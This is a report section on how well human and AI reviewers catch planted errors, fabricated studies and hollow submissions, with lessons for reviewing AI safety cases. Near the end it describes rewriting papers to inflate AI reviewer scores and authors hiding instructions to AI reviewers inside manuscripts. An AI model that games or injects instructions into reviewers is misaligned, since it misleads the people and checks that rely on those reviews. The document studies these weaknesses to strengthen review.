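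Choosing reviewers carefully may work better than training them for a day. Editors at the *Annals of Emergency Medicine* rate every review they receive. *Perceptions of Conflict of Interest Disclosures among Peer Reviewers* (Lippert, Callaham and Lo, 2011) reports a correlation of 0.53 between this rating and a reviewer's ability to find deliberate errors in a test manuscript, which accounts for a little over a quarter of the variation between reviewers. An organisation that hires reviewers for AI safety documents could use past ratings to screen out weak ones, but it would still learn something from testing the rest.

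### Does it matter whether reviewers know?

In a smaller trial published in 1998, Fiona Godlee and two colleagues added eight weaknesses to a paper that a journal had already accepted. They sent it to 420 reviewers and got 221 reports back. Reviewers mentioned two weaknesses on average. None mentioned more than five, according to the summary in the Peer Review Congress's *1997 Abstracts* (1997).

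The researchers mainly tested whether reviews improve when reviewers don't know who wrote the paper or have to sign their reports. Neither condition significantly changed the number of weaknesses reviewers mentioned. However, reviewers who didn't know the authors' names had about half the odds of recommending rejection, though the uncertainty range included almost no effect. If two-thirds of the reviewers who knew the names had recommended rejection, halving the odds would reduce that share to one half. Reviewers can therefore become more lenient without finding fewer faults, and a test that counts only the faults they find could miss the change.

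One of the five groups received the paper in the journal's usual way and did not know about the study. This group did not perform significantly differently from the rest, and that is the closest these trials come to comparing covert and announced tests. The result offers some reassurance to anyone who would rather not deceive reviewers, but each group returned only about 44 reports on average, too few to rule out a modest difference. Knowing that a paper is part of a study is also a weaker warning than being told that it may contain deliberate faults. In the later *BMJ* trial, some reviewers looked up the test papers, realised they had been deliberately corrupted, and searched harder for errors.

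### Reviewers who stop at a fatal flaw

Trisha Greenhalgh, a professor of primary care at Oxford, was a reviewer in one of these tests without knowing it. She described her experience in a letter to *Times Higher Education* after Richard Smith, a former editor of the *BMJ*, cited the test as evidence that peer review does not work. The test was probably Godlee's trial, judging by the details Smith gave.

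Greenhalgh had told the journal that the paper had several fatal flaws and would probably never be publishable. She listed three and offered to look more closely if the editors wanted a fuller report, but they never asked for one. She was sure that many other reviewers had also fired "a quick paragraph to hole the paper below the waterline" and gone back to work. If so, a reviewer who found only three of the eight errors may still have done all that the editor needed.

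Smith replied that she had no evidence about what other reviewers had done and that, as far as he could remember, she was wrong. He added that the *BMJ* had run similar studies more than once and most reviewers still missed most errors.

Schroter and colleagues accept that some of their reviewers may have stopped once they had found enough errors to recommend rejection. Their figures suggest that Greenhalgh is partly right. Untrained reviewers of the second paper found only 24% of its major errors, yet 76% of them recommended rejecting it. Judging these reviewers by the error count alone would make them seem much worse at advising an editor than they were.

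Her explanation doesn't work for the reviewers who did not recommend rejection. A reviewer who wants a paper revised has good reason to list its errors, but these reviewers found fewer errors than those who recommended rejection. More than 60% of them failed to mention the biased randomisation. Between about a quarter and a third of untrained reviewers did not recommend rejecting a paper with nine major errors. Some of them may have asked for major revisions, which is a milder failure than recommending publication as it stood.

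The rejection figures may flatter reviewers, because without control submissions nobody knows how many sound papers they would also have rejected.

Stopping early is also more of a problem in AI safety than at a journal. If a journal rejects a paper, it hardly matters whether the reviewer listed three faults or nine. METR could not reject Anthropic's sabotage report. A developer that receives a list of three faults may correct only those and leave the others in a document its executives rely on. Testers can avoid some of the ambiguity by asking reviewers for every serious fault they see, or by planting only one fault in each document.

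### Unsupported conclusions and welcome results

In another 1998 trial, Baxt and colleagues sent reviewers a fictitious manuscript with deliberate errors. According to Lippert and colleagues, 68% of the reviewers did not realise that the results failed to support the conclusions. This is more worrying than missing methodological errors, because the conclusion is often the only part busy readers remember. Greenhalgh's objection may account for some of the 68%, since reviewers who had already condemned the methods might not bother to criticise the conclusions, though even a short list of fatal flaws should include an unsupported conclusion.

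Emerson and colleagues tested whether reviewers judge a paper differently when its result is positive. They wrote two versions of a paper on a fictitious clinical trial and sent them to reviewers at two orthopaedic journals. The treatment worked in one version and made no difference in the other, but the methods and planted errors were the same. The European Association of Science Editors reports in *Positive-outcome bias in peer review* (2010) that 210 reviewers took part and were significantly more likely to recommend publishing the version with the positive result.

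Global Family Doctor's *Positive outcome bias in peer review of journal submissions* reports that reviewers found an average of 0.41 errors in the version where the treatment worked and 0.85 in the version where it didn't. They also gave the methods section a higher score when the treatment worked (8.24 versus 7.53), although the section was identical in both versions.

Perhaps a pleasing result made reviewers less watchful. Or perhaps those who found the negative result dull decided to reject the paper first and then looked for reasons. The second explanation would also complicate the *BMJ* results, because some reviewers may have listed more errors after they had already decided to reject.

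### The same errors in a capability evaluation

Suppose the invented model Heron 2 were real, and its honest but careless developer gave 80 volunteers a laboratory-planning task and let them choose whether to use Heron 2 or only a search engine. If the trained biologists mostly chose the search engine, the model would look less helpful than it is. Letting volunteers choose their own group is equivalent to biased randomisation, the error that medical reviewers caught most often. Reviewers of capability reports should have a fair chance of catching it too, provided the report explains how the groups were formed.

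An error of context would be harder to spot. The developer might describe 31% on its virology questions as a low score without mentioning that practising virologists average 25%. All the figures would be correct, so a reviewer would notice the problem only by knowing the field or asking how people score on the same test. That may be why reviewers at the *BMJ* so often missed errors of this kind.

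Most of Baxt's reviewers missed a gap between results and conclusions, though METR noticed one in Anthropic's February risk report. A safety report with such a gap might conclude from a set of single questions that Heron 2 could not help anyone make a dangerous virus. Those questions are weak evidence of what a determined user could achieve with the model over several weeks.

Figures can also be inconsistent. The summary might give Heron 2's score on 400 questions while a table in the appendix covers only 340, because someone left out the 60 the model refused to answer. Reviewers may be poor at spotting this. NHS's *Effect of revealing authors conflicts of interests in peer review* mentions a study in which 260 readers missed 95% of the 39 discrepancies in a report of a clinical trial.

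Emerson's finding is harder to apply to AI safety reviews. In medicine, a treatment that works is both more interesting and more welcome than one that doesn't. In a capability evaluation, it is more interesting to find that a model can help build a weapon, but the developer, at least, would rather find that it can't. Reviewers might go easier on either result. A tester could find out which by copying Emerson's design and writing two reports with the same methods and planted errors but opposite results.

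The medical detection rates are most relevant to conference referees who read alignment papers, because they work under conditions similar to those of medical reviewers. These referees may do even worse, since medicine has had decades to agree on what a good clinical trial looks like and AI evaluation has few comparable standards. METR's reviewers had far more time and access, so they would probably catch more than one error in three. Using several reviewers should also help, unless they all miss the same errors.

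## What happened when investigators sent fake files to official approval bodies?

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which carries out investigations for Congress, has tested two official approval systems with applications from companies it invented. One of three research ethics boards approved a trial of a non-existent surgical gel, and the Energy Star programme certified 15 of 20 non-existent products as energy-efficient. Journalists have tried similar tests on the firms that certify medical implants in Europe, but those tests ended before any firm issued a certificate.

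These cases resemble AI safety review more closely than the journal hoaxes do. The company seeking approval writes the file itself, and in the medical cases approval lets it do something that could injure people who have never seen the file. An AI developer submitting a safety case is in much the same position. But companies needed approval from the ethics boards and implant certifiers to go ahead, while most AI reviewers don't have that power.

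### An invented gel and three ethics boards

In the United States, a company that wants to try a new drug or implant on people needs the approval of an institutional review board, a panel of doctors, scientists and laypeople. Many boards belong to universities, but some are private companies that review other organisations' research. In *Human Subjects Research*, Kutz (2009) told Congress how his team at the Government Accountability Office (GAO) had tested three private boards.

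The investigators made up a device company, a researcher and a gel called Adhesiabloc, which would be put into a woman's abdomen after surgery to help her heal. They forged the researcher's CV and medical licence. They modelled the gel on a real product that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had withdrawn because it harmed patients, as Katsnelson explained in *Trial safety lacking, says GAO*. They had no expertise in the subject and put the trial plan together from material they found online. The results are weak evidence about boards in general, because the investigators tested only a small number and chose ones that asked for relatively little initial paperwork.

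Coast IRB, a for-profit board in Colorado, approved the trial after asking for minor changes, mainly a consent form that a ten-year-old could read. The investigators had told Coast that the FDA had already cleared the gel for sale. Coast accepted this as a reason not to assess the gel's risks, although a search of the FDA's public database would have shown no such clearance.

One of Coast's doctors wondered whether the claim was true. According to the opening statements in the House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *Institutional Review Boards That Oversee Experimental Human Testing for Profit* (2012), he told his colleagues that he would approve the trial either way. The chair relied on his recommendation and voted yes without reading the whole plan, and the board approved the trial 7 to 0. Coast usually voted within 48 hours of receiving a plan. It had also sent out a coupon for a free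 review.

The other two boards asked questions that the investigators could not answer. One wanted the results of the animal tests mentioned in the plan, and the other wanted the diagram on which the surgeon would record his incisions. The investigators withdrew. When they telephoned later, an employee of the first board called the plan "junk", and a member of the second said his board had voted unanimously to reject it.

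None of the three boards questioned the forged CV or licence. Two turned the plan down because the file contained no good evidence that the gel was safe, an objection they would also have had to a real company. They had not discovered that this one was fake. A tester who counted only whether the boards spotted the forgery would have recorded three failures and missed that only Coast approved the plan.

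Coast complained that the government had framed it, and said it had no reason to look for fakes because nobody sends them. The medical director of another private board told Katsnelson that ordinary checks would have caught this one. Coast's own experience supports him, since its staff needed only four or five hours to find that the study was fake when Congress asked for its records five months after the approval.

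The test led Coast to agree in April 2009 to take on no new FDA-regulated studies and to let no new patients into existing ones. It was overseeing about 300 studies at the time. In FDA's *Questions and Answers on Coast IRB April 14, 2009 Warning Letter* (2009), officials described the restrictions as a precaution and said they knew of no particular study that failed to protect its patients. Coast closed within weeks, according to CenterWatch's *Coast IRB to Close in Wake of GAO Investigation* (2009).

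### A board with a dog as its president

The GAO also invented a review board. Its office was a mailbox, and its president was a three-legged dog called Trooper. The Department of Health and Human Services registered the board through an online form. The investigators advertised "Fast Approval!", and a real company asked the board to approve an extra clinic for a trial involving invasive surgery. Someone at the company later said it chose the board for its low price and quick turnaround. Five other companies also enquired.

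Next, the invented device company applied to the department for an "assurance". An organisation must make this formal promise to follow the ethics rules before it can get federal money for research on people. The application named the bogus board as the company's reviewer, and the department approved it. The names on the GAO's paperwork included April Phuls, Alan Ruse and the town of Chetesville, Arizona.

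Officials told Kutz that three employees handled about 300 board registrations and 300 assurance applications a month. The employees checked that the forms were complete, but not that the information was true. The law required the department to consider whether the named board was adequate. The director of the responsible office said he would need more staff to do that, but officials said they would not think it worthwhile even with more resources. They expected false applicants to be caught later, when they applied for a grant.

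That may be a reasonable way to protect grant money, but people used the assurance for other purposes. Although it had been issued without any checking, representatives of one of the boards that refused the gel said that the assurance number on the company's website had made the company seem credible. Something similar could happen in AI if a safety case cited an outside evaluation and reviewers assumed that the evaluator had verified more than it had.

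Federal oversight of the boards was still limited years later. GAO's *Institutional Review Boards* (2023) reported about 2,300 US boards and found that one of the agencies responsible for overseeing them aimed to do only three or four routine inspections a year.

### The petrol-powered alarm clock

Energy Star is a US government label for products that use less energy than most. In 2010, the Environmental Protection Agency and the Department of Energy ran it together, and the label made some products eligible for tax credits and rebates. For GAO's *Energy Star Program* (2010), investigators set up four fake manufacturers and submitted 20 fake products. They gave each product figures that met the programme's requirements, so staff could not reject it just by comparing its figures with the rules.

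The programme required independent verification for only four of the 20 products. Both rejections came from those four.

| | Certified | Rejected | No answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Independent verification required (4 products) | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| No independent verification required (16 products) | 14 | 0 | 2 |

One of the certified products was a petrol-powered alarm clock, 18 inches high, with the model name Black Gold. The investigators described it on the form as "surprisingly quiet" and submitted it through an automated system that alerted staff only to unusual figures. Officials admitted that probably nobody had read the description.

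A person did look at the form for a dehumidifier that was supposedly 20% more efficient than any similar product on the list. Energy Star emailed the manufacturer to ask whether the figure was correct. The investigators, posing as the manufacturer, confirmed it without giving any evidence, and Energy Star approved the dehumidifier.

Independent verification worked only when officials contacted the laboratory themselves. The investigators claimed that an institute had tested their ventilating fan. Officials asked the institute, learned that it had not, and rejected the fan. They rejected a light bulb in much the same way. The investigators also submitted an air cleaner, which the company's website pictured as a space heater with a feather duster and fly strips attached. The form asked for the file number of a safety test by another laboratory, and the investigators left it blank. Officials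 asked the manufacturer, who assured them that the product met the standard, and they certified it.

Officials replied that the programme had other safeguards. They tested some popular products already on sale, and manufacturers tested competitors' products and reported false claims. The GAO did not examine these safeguards, so its 15 certifications don't show how long a false claim would have survived in the shops. However, it noted that the two agencies' own inspectors had found the testing of products on sale inadequate.

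By 10 April 2010, about two weeks after the GAO published its findings, the agencies had stopped approving products automatically or on the manufacturer's word. Wendt (2010), in *Energy Star Beefs Up Requirements and Enforcement*, reported that staff now had to review every product and that manufacturers had to supply results from independent laboratories. The Environmental Protection Agency had announced plans for more independent testing in December 2009, so the GAO's test probably sped up the reform more than it caused it.

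### Fake implants in Europe

In the European Union, a manufacturer cannot sell an implant without a certificate from a "notified body", often a private company that the manufacturer pays. In 2012 the *BMJ* and the *Daily Telegraph*, a British newspaper, tested this system by presenting 14 notified bodies in five countries with a file for a fictitious metal hip based on one that had been recalled worldwide. The file mentioned tests in which the hip had released potentially toxic amounts of metal into the body. The *BMJ* said in a press release that the hip had passed as having an acceptable design (*BMJ and Daily Telegraph's fake hip exposes failing European device regulation*, Medical Xpress, 2012).

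The Slovak certifier EVPÚ signed a contract, took half of its €2,750 fee and marked the pages on the hip implant's design "OK". But it also asked for more documents, including some on manufacturing, and never issued a certificate, as Cuprik (2012) reported in *UK daily investigates Slovak licensing body*. Officials said in the Hungarian Ministry of Human Resources' *Investigation ends regarding certification procedure suspected of being inappropriate* that the certifiers in Hungary had known of the risks and had not made the reporters an offer.

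A Dutch television programme, *Radar*, ran into the same difficulty in 2014. In *How reporting on the medical device industry has changed* (2023), published by the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ), the reporter Jet Schouten describes how her team cut up the net from a bag of mandarins, photographed it and presented it to certifiers as an implant for women with a prolapse. According to the file, the implant would permanently injure 30% of the women who received it. Three certifiers reviewed the file and none raised a safety concern, though formal approval would have required proof of a factory (ICIJ, 2019).

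TÜV Austria, one of the certifiers, disputed this account in *Rectificatie televisie-uitzending 'Radar', 1-12 & 8-12-2014* (2014). The company said that it had given the reporters a list of 14 objections, that it had repeatedly asked for a sample, and that certification had not begun. *Radar* had filmed the list but not mentioned it. The two accounts can be reconciled, because the three objections that TÜV Austria considered most important were all about missing or badly prepared documents, such as the product's risk analysis, and not about the injury rate. TÜV Austria said that its medical experts would have examined the content later, but the test ended too early to show whether they would have noticed the injury rate.

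Neither test can therefore provide a detection rate, but they are better evidence of how certifiers treated potential customers. An EVPÚ employee was secretly recorded saying that "we just cross the line" and tell applicants what to change, although the rules barred certifiers from acting as consultants. A representative of a Czech certifier said the company was on the manufacturers' side, not the patients'. Both companies objected that the journalists had edited the recordings misleadingly.

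An open inspection of real files produced stronger evidence about what certifiers let through. The Dutch public health institute RIVM examined the files for two mesh implants of the kind Schouten had imitated. It reported in *Beoordeling van technische dossiers van twee transvaginale bekkenbodemmatjes* (2020) that both manufacturers had relied on clinical data from other products without properly showing that those products were equivalent to their own. RIVM also examined the files for nine mesh implants in use in the Netherlands in 2018 and found that they did not properly support the implants' safety and performance.

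A file like this has the same fault as a hollow submission, except that nobody planted it. RIVM points out that a poor file does not prove that the product is bad. But such files suggest that a second team could examine AI safety reviews without deceiving anyone, by rechecking documents that have already passed.

### Does AI safety review have the same weaknesses?

Energy Star mostly relied on manufacturers' own claims, and AI regulators in the EU and California can similarly rely on developers' reports. The EU AI Office can intervene after a model is released, much as Energy Star could test a refrigerator after it went on sale. But a dangerous model could do irreversible harm before anyone discovers the problem, whereas an inefficient refrigerator only wastes some electricity.

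The EU code requires random samples from each evaluation, which gives the AI Office something that Energy Star's staff lacked. But a developer willing to invent results could also invent the samples.

AI reviewers have less reason to worry that the applicant does not exist. Only a few companies build the most capable models, and a fake company with only a mailbox could not pass for one of them. Conference referees are more exposed because a paper can come from people they have never heard of. For other AI reviewers, the closer comparison is the gel's claimed FDA clearance, a false statement about a third party that one search would have disproved. If a developer writes that an outside laboratory tested its model and found nothing alarming, a reviewer can ask the laboratory whether that is true and whether it tested the same version.

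Payment by the applicant is harder to assess. The European certifiers charged between €2,750 and €50,000 for a certificate and competed on price, speed and success rates. Staff at a Seoul firm that worked with the Czech certifier told undercover reporters, "We only focus on how to help our clients" (Cohen, 2012, *Manufacturers offered helping hand with EU approval*). The *Telegraph* also said that EVPÚ's fee depended on the implant passing, the kind of arrangement that Harnad wanted journals to abandon.

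Even so, a paid review can be good. All three boards that received the gel were private and presumably charged for their work, yet two reviewed it thoroughly. The risk of a bad review is probably greatest when reviewers compete for customers and nobody checks the quality of their work.

Some AI reviewers clearly depend on the company they review, such as internal teams whose salaries the developer pays. It is often impossible to tell whether outside evaluators depend on the developer too. Even an evaluator that charges nothing has a reason to be gentle if it relies on the developer for access to unreleased models or confidential documents.

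Applicants who can choose their reviewer can also keep applying until one approves. If each certifier independently refuses a bad file nine times out of ten, a manufacturer that can try five in turn has a 41% chance of getting it approved. British MPs found that manufacturers were seeking out the least strict regimes. In *Tighten safety on medical implants* (UK Parliament, 2012), they called for a public record of every approach a manufacturer makes to a certifier.

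AI developers cannot pick a more lenient AI Office, and they don't need a favourable outside review to release a model, so they have less reason to shop around. But they choose which evaluators to invite and whether to invite them back, and they may be able to block publication of a critical review, as Anthropic could have done with METR's. A public record like the one the MPs wanted would also help here if it listed every evaluator a developer had approached, including those whose reviews were never published.

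## Can AI reviewers tell fabricated or faulty papers from sound ones?

AI reviewers have become fairly good at finding errors in a paper's text, but there is little evidence that they can recognise a paper whose experiments never took place. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) planted errors in machine learning papers, and the best AI reviewer found 81% of them. In *BadScientist*, Jiang, Feng and colleagues (2025) tested AI reviewers on wholly fabricated papers. The reviewer that best distinguished fake papers from genuine ones caught 82% of the fakes but also flagged 45% of the genuine papers. Nobody appears to have repeated that test with newer models.

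### How conferences and journals use AI reviewers

An AI reviewer is a language model used to judge a document, alone or alongside human reviewers. Conferences are interested in AI reviewers partly because there are more papers than people can read carefully. In *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool*, Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues (2026) estimate that submissions to three leading AI conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, rose from about 33,000 in 2024 to 74,000 in 2026.

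*Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (Baumann, Pei and colleagues, 2026) describes how the conferences have responded in different ways. AAAI, another large AI conference, added an AI review to the human ones for its 2026 meeting. Survey respondents preferred the AI reviews on six of nine criteria, including finding technical errors, but thought the AI reviews were more likely to dwell on minor issues and to contain technical errors of their own. At ICLR 2026, detection software classed 21% of about 76,000 reviews as fully AI-written. ICML 2026 let some reviewers use AI for limited purposes and banned it for others. The organisers used watermarked PDFs to catch some reviewers who broke the ban, and rejected 497 papers as a result.

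Journals have similar difficulties. *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) cites a *Nature* survey in which more than half of researchers said they used AI tools in peer review, often against the rules.

Google let authors run its Paper Assistant Tool, an AI reviewer, on their manuscripts before submitting them to ICML or to STOC, a theoretical computer science conference. Of the 733 ICML authors who answered a survey, 35% said the tool had found a substantial gap in their theory. Only 65% said its feedback was mostly or entirely factual.

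Some alignment papers go to these same conferences, so AI reviewers have almost certainly judged some of them already. A short-staffed developer or regulator could also use the same models to read risk reports. Researchers have tried AI tools that look for doubts in safety cases and asked models to judge safety research proposals. But most of the evidence is about ordinary conference papers, which are much easier to experiment with because thousands are public and come with human reviews.

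### Papers about experiments that nobody ran

Jiang and colleagues had GPT-5 write machine learning papers without running any experiments. The model invented the results and drew the graphs. It wrote the papers in six versions, each presenting the results in a different misleading way. According to Agents4Science's *Code Audit Report* (2025), an AI-written check of the study's code, each version had four papers on each of 25 topics, for 600 papers in all. Three OpenAI models (o3, o4-mini and GPT-4.1) then scored each paper out of ten, and the team averaged their scores.

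To turn the average score into a decision, the team had the same models score 200 real submissions to ICLR 2025 and used the results to set two pass marks. The first, 7, passed a share of the real papers as close as possible to ICLR's 32% acceptance rate. The second was 6.67. The team estimated that real papers scoring at least this high had at least a 50% chance of having been accepted by ICLR.

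Depending on the version, between 32% and 67% of the fabricated papers passed at the stricter pass mark, and between 49% and 82% passed at the lower one. The difference between the marks is small, since one extra point from one of the three reviewers raises an average from 6.67 to 7. Yet the pass rate was at least 15 percentage points higher at the lower mark in every version, so many of the fabricated papers were borderline.

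The comparison with real papers is more worrying than the 82%. About a third of real submissions would pass the stricter threshold, and every version of the fake papers passed at about that rate or higher. Judging by these three models' scores, the fakes were at least as good as the typical submission to a leading conference.

The AI reviewers had only the text of the papers, and human referees might not have done better with the same material. Jiang and colleagues did not give the fakes to human reviewers, so we can't tell from their study whether people are harder to fool.

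The team also asked the models directly whether papers contained fabricated or unsupported material, using 50 fake papers and, as controls, 50 real ICLR submissions. In one setting the model also wrote a normal review, and in the other it only had to look for fabrication.

| Model and task | Fakes flagged | Genuine papers flagged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| o3, with a review | 82% | 45% |
| o3, detection only | 98% | 84% |
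| o4-mini, with a review | 0% | 8% |
| o4-mini, detection only | 64% | 74% |
| GPT-4.1, with a review | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1, detection only | 24% | 12% |

Only o3 did clearly better than guessing, and only when it also wrote a review. o4-mini flagged genuine papers more often than fabricated ones. Even o3's better result would be hard to use, because if one submission in 20 were fabricated, o3 would flag about 47 of every 100 papers, only four of them fabricated.

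Some of these false alarms may be partly justified, because the models had to flag unsupported claims as well as invented ones, and a real submission may well contain an unsupported claim. With only 50 papers in each group, the percentages could easily be off by ten points.

The Agents4Science audit contains a clearer false alarm. In October 2025, the AI auditor for Agents4Science, an experimental conference with AI authors and AI reviewers, examined the code for *BadScientist*. It correctly noticed that the results and analysis scripts were missing from the package. But it also listed as a critical problem that the study relied on models that "do not exist", including GPT-5 and o3, both of which existed. The auditor was going by what it knew of OpenAI's models as of January 2025. An AI reviewer of a risk report could often make this mistake, because such reports tend to be about models newer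 than the reviewer's training data.

### Doubtful reviewers who still recommended acceptance

The reviewers in *BadScientist* sometimes raised concerns about a fake paper's integrity and still gave it a passing score. Depending on the version, at least one of the three reviewers raised such a concern about 31% to 52% of the fake papers. Most of these concerns came from o3, which still passed between 26% and 52% of the papers it had flagged. In three of the six versions, o4-mini passed every paper it had flagged, but it raised so few concerns that these were only a handful of papers.

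Asking the AI reviewers for an explicit verdict on integrity led them to express more concerns but did not lower their scores. In the mixed set of real and fake papers, the share with at least one expressed concern rose from 57% to 86%, while the share that met the stricter acceptance threshold rose from 28% to 44%. Half of these papers were genuine, so some of the extra acceptances may have been correct.

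One likely reason is that nothing required the score to reflect the concern. A reviewer who gives one overall mark for a paper's methods, importance and clarity can treat possible fraud as one weakness among several. Some editors in Bohannon's sting also accepted a paper that a reviewer had criticised, but the criticism and the decision came from different people, whereas here one model produced both. Jiang and colleagues recommend not accepting a paper with an integrity flag unless a senior reviewer overrules the flag. A company that used AI reviewers on its safety cases could adopt the same rule.

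### What counts as finding an error?

Other researchers have tested whether models can find a particular error in a paper, and the models' scores depend heavily on what the researchers count as finding it.

In *FLAWS*, Xi, Rao and colleagues (2025) had GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro plant errors in papers from ICML 2025. Each of the 713 test papers contained one planted error that undermined one of its main claims. The reviewing model was asked to find errors and could return up to ten passages, most serious first. It scored a hit if any of these matched a passage affected by the planted error, even if it did not say what was wrong.

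In November 2025 the best model, GPT-5, returned a passage containing the planted error for 39.1% of the papers. Its first choice was right only 9.0% of the time. It typically returned nine passages, so a person using it would have had to check a lot of text to find those errors.

*When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (Son, Hong and colleagues, 2025) introduces SPOT, a benchmark of 91 real errors in 83 papers from 2024 onwards. The papers' authors had admitted every error. A model scored a hit only if it gave the right location and a second model judged that it had described the same error. In May 2025 the best model, o3, found 21.1% of the errors, and 6.1% of its flags were hits.

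SPOT counts any flag that doesn't match an error on its list as false, although a paper may have faults that nobody has reported. To check whether this was unfair, experts read the models' unmatched criticisms of a few withdrawn papers. They found one error that was not on the list, a wrong unit of measurement. Most of the other criticisms seem to have been misunderstandings by the models, some of which resembled students' mistakes.

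*FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) uses texts shorter than papers. Its five datasets contain solutions and arguments in medicine, mathematics, science, programming and the invented language Lojban, with the flaws marked by experts. A model is credited with finding a flaw only if a judging model accepts its description as matching the experts' description. This matters because a model can reject a bad argument for the wrong reason. On some tasks, human experts did better than the best model tested. The models all dated from early 2025 or before.

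The expert markings also show how hard it is to decide what counts as a flaw. Recchia and colleagues had two doctors check each of 2,383 sentences in the arguments about surgery. At least one doctor objected to 1,077 of them, but for 479 of these the other doctor saw no problem. Whether an AI reviewer was right to flag one of those 479 sentences would depend on which doctor's judgment was used. Disagreement over safety cases is likely to be at least as common, because standards there are less settled.

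### Why planted, fabricated and real errors give different scores

A tester who plants an error usually changes a few passages and leaves the rest of the paper alone. The changed passages may then contradict a table or an equation elsewhere, and a model can find the error by comparing the two. A fabricated paper may contain no such contradiction, because the same author invented everything together. Real errors remain only because the authors, who know the work best, and often the referees missed them, so few are easy to find.

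Testers also decide how hard their errors are to find. Xi and colleagues discarded every planted error that the model that created it could find. The checks up to that point left 7% of GPT-5's errors and 39% of Gemini's. GPT-5's score of 39.1% on the remaining errors is weak evidence of how many ordinary mistakes it would find. Son and colleagues made their test easier in one respect by leaving out errors that a reader could detect only with outside data or code.

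Detection rates also depend on the type of error. With four attempts at each SPOT paper, o3 found 63% of the faulty equations and proofs but none of the duplicated images. GPT-4.1, a weaker model on most tasks, found 44% of the duplicated images.

Suppose a developer writes a risk report on one of its models. If someone miscopies a score from one page to another, planted-error tests are a fair guide to whether an AI reviewer would notice. If the developer's scientists misunderstand their own statistics, SPOT is a closer match. If they never ran the evaluation, *BadScientist* is the only relevant study in this group, and a reviewer would do better to ask for the logs.

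### The same evidence in better prose

Baumann and colleagues tested whether good writing alone can raise an AI reviewer's score, which matters because a hollow submission has little else to offer. They had a language model rewrite each of 60 papers submitted to ICLR 2026, without adding any experiments, for about 25 cents per paper. They then compared the scores that GPT-5.1, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave the original and rewritten versions. Across 24 combinations of instructions and models, the average score rose by 0.45 points on a ten-point scale.

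Baumann and colleagues accept that AI can make papers more readable, and a clearer paper could reasonably deserve a higher score. But they found that the rewriting mainly added words of caution and emphasis, such as "suggests" and "robust". The more substantial changes were mostly interpretations that the results did not support, and where these were added, the score went up even though the paper got worse.

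A rise of 0.45 points could get a borderline paper accepted, but not a terrible one. In *BadScientist*, moving the pass mark by a third of a point changed the decision on about one in six fake papers.

Other researchers report larger effects. In *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026), repeated rewriting raised scores by an average of 1.21 points. *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?* (2026) objects that researchers in this area mostly look for rewrites that succeed, which would exaggerate the effect of ordinary editing. This objection applies less to the 0.45 figure, an average that includes the papers whose scores fell. Some authors have also hidden instructions to AI reviewers in their manuscripts, which most conferences forbid.

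These experiments are only indirect evidence about hollow submissions. The ICLR papers presumably contained relevant evidence, and nobody tested whether human reviewers also preferred the rewritten versions. A closer test would give AI reviewers plain and polished versions of a safety case whose evidence does not support its conclusion. Until someone runs that test, a high score from an AI reviewer is weak evidence that a safety case is well supported, especially if its authors could first try several drafts on the same model.

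### How much better are the models of 2026?

*BadScientist*, FLAWS and SPOT tested models that are now old. In tests, models from 2026 were much better at finding errors, but those tests did not cover fabrication.

Zubeldia and colleagues planted 357 errors in 15 machine learning papers and 15 astrophysics papers. The papers had appeared online in April and July 2026, too late for the tested models to have seen them in training. The errors ranged from subtle ones, such as a small change to a decimal, to blatant ones, such as percentages that added up to more than 100. The team tested each of three leading models with a one-sentence request for a referee's report and, separately, with nearly 1,000 lines of instructions about what to check. A panel of three other models then decided whether each review had identified each error.

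| Model, on machine learning papers | Errors found with one sentence | Errors found with long instructions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 | 64% | 81% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 44% | 72% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11% | 51% |

The best of these scores can't be compared with the much lower rate in the *BMJ* trials, where reviewers found about a third of the major errors, because no human reviewers read these papers and the *BMJ* errors were of a different kind. But the table shows that knowing an AI reviewed a paper is not very informative without knowing which model it was and what it had to check. Gemini with a one-sentence prompt and GPT-5.5 with a long brief had detection rates 70 percentage points apart.

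Skepthical, the team's own system, did best on astrophysics papers, finding 71% of the errors. It combines models from three companies and always fetches the cited papers, which helped it find 47% of the false statements about other people's work. Claude Code, an AI agent, could also have fetched the cited papers but never did, and it found at most 27%. Coast IRB similarly failed to search the FDA's database for the gel's supposed clearance. An organisation that wants an AI reviewer to verify claims about outside evaluations should require it to look up the sources.

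The team also submitted unaltered copies of the papers as controls. With the long instructions, GPT-5.5 made 69 criticisms of the 15 sound machine learning papers, and the judges rejected nine of these criticisms (13%) as clearly false. This is much better than the result in SPOT, which counted only one flag in 16 as correct, although SPOT treated every unlisted criticism as false. The 13% is also not comparable with o3's 45% in *BadScientist*, which was a share of papers, not of criticisms. Objections to the mathematics were the least reliable. Across the leading systems, the judges rejected 67% of those raised about the machine learning papers.

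Google's Paper Assistant Tool, which divides a paper among several AI agents, has achieved an even higher detection rate on real errors. In June 2026, Jayaram and colleagues reported that it found 26 of the 29 faulty equations and proofs in SPOT's mathematics and computer science papers, while Gemini 3.1 Pro alone found 16. They marked more leniently than Son and colleagues, so only part of the rise from 21.1% reflects better models. The faults had also been public for some time, so a newer model may have been trained on them, and the tool can search the web. The team gave no precision figure for this test, which leaves it unclear how many false criticisms the tool also made.

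Newer models are not always better reviewers. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) compares AI reviews of papers from *Nature* and its sister journals, with the help of 45 scientists. GPT-5.4 raised 27% of the points listed by humans, while the older GPT-5.2 raised 32%. But 94% of GPT-5.4's criticisms were sound, compared with 89% of GPT-5.2's. A user's choice between them might depend on whether they worry more about missed faults or about the time needed to check criticisms.

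Models also differ in how generously they score papers. Li and colleagues found that most of the 12 models they tested gave higher marks than human reviewers, while GPT-5.4 was about half a point stricter on ICLR papers. In *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026), GPT-5.5 ranked the stronger paper higher in 83% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%. So the best models can to some extent tell better papers from worse ones even without planted errors.

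Using several systems can catch errors that the best one misses. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026), GPT-5.5 found 71 of 100 planted errors in June 2026 and the weakest system found 30, but all the systems together found 93.

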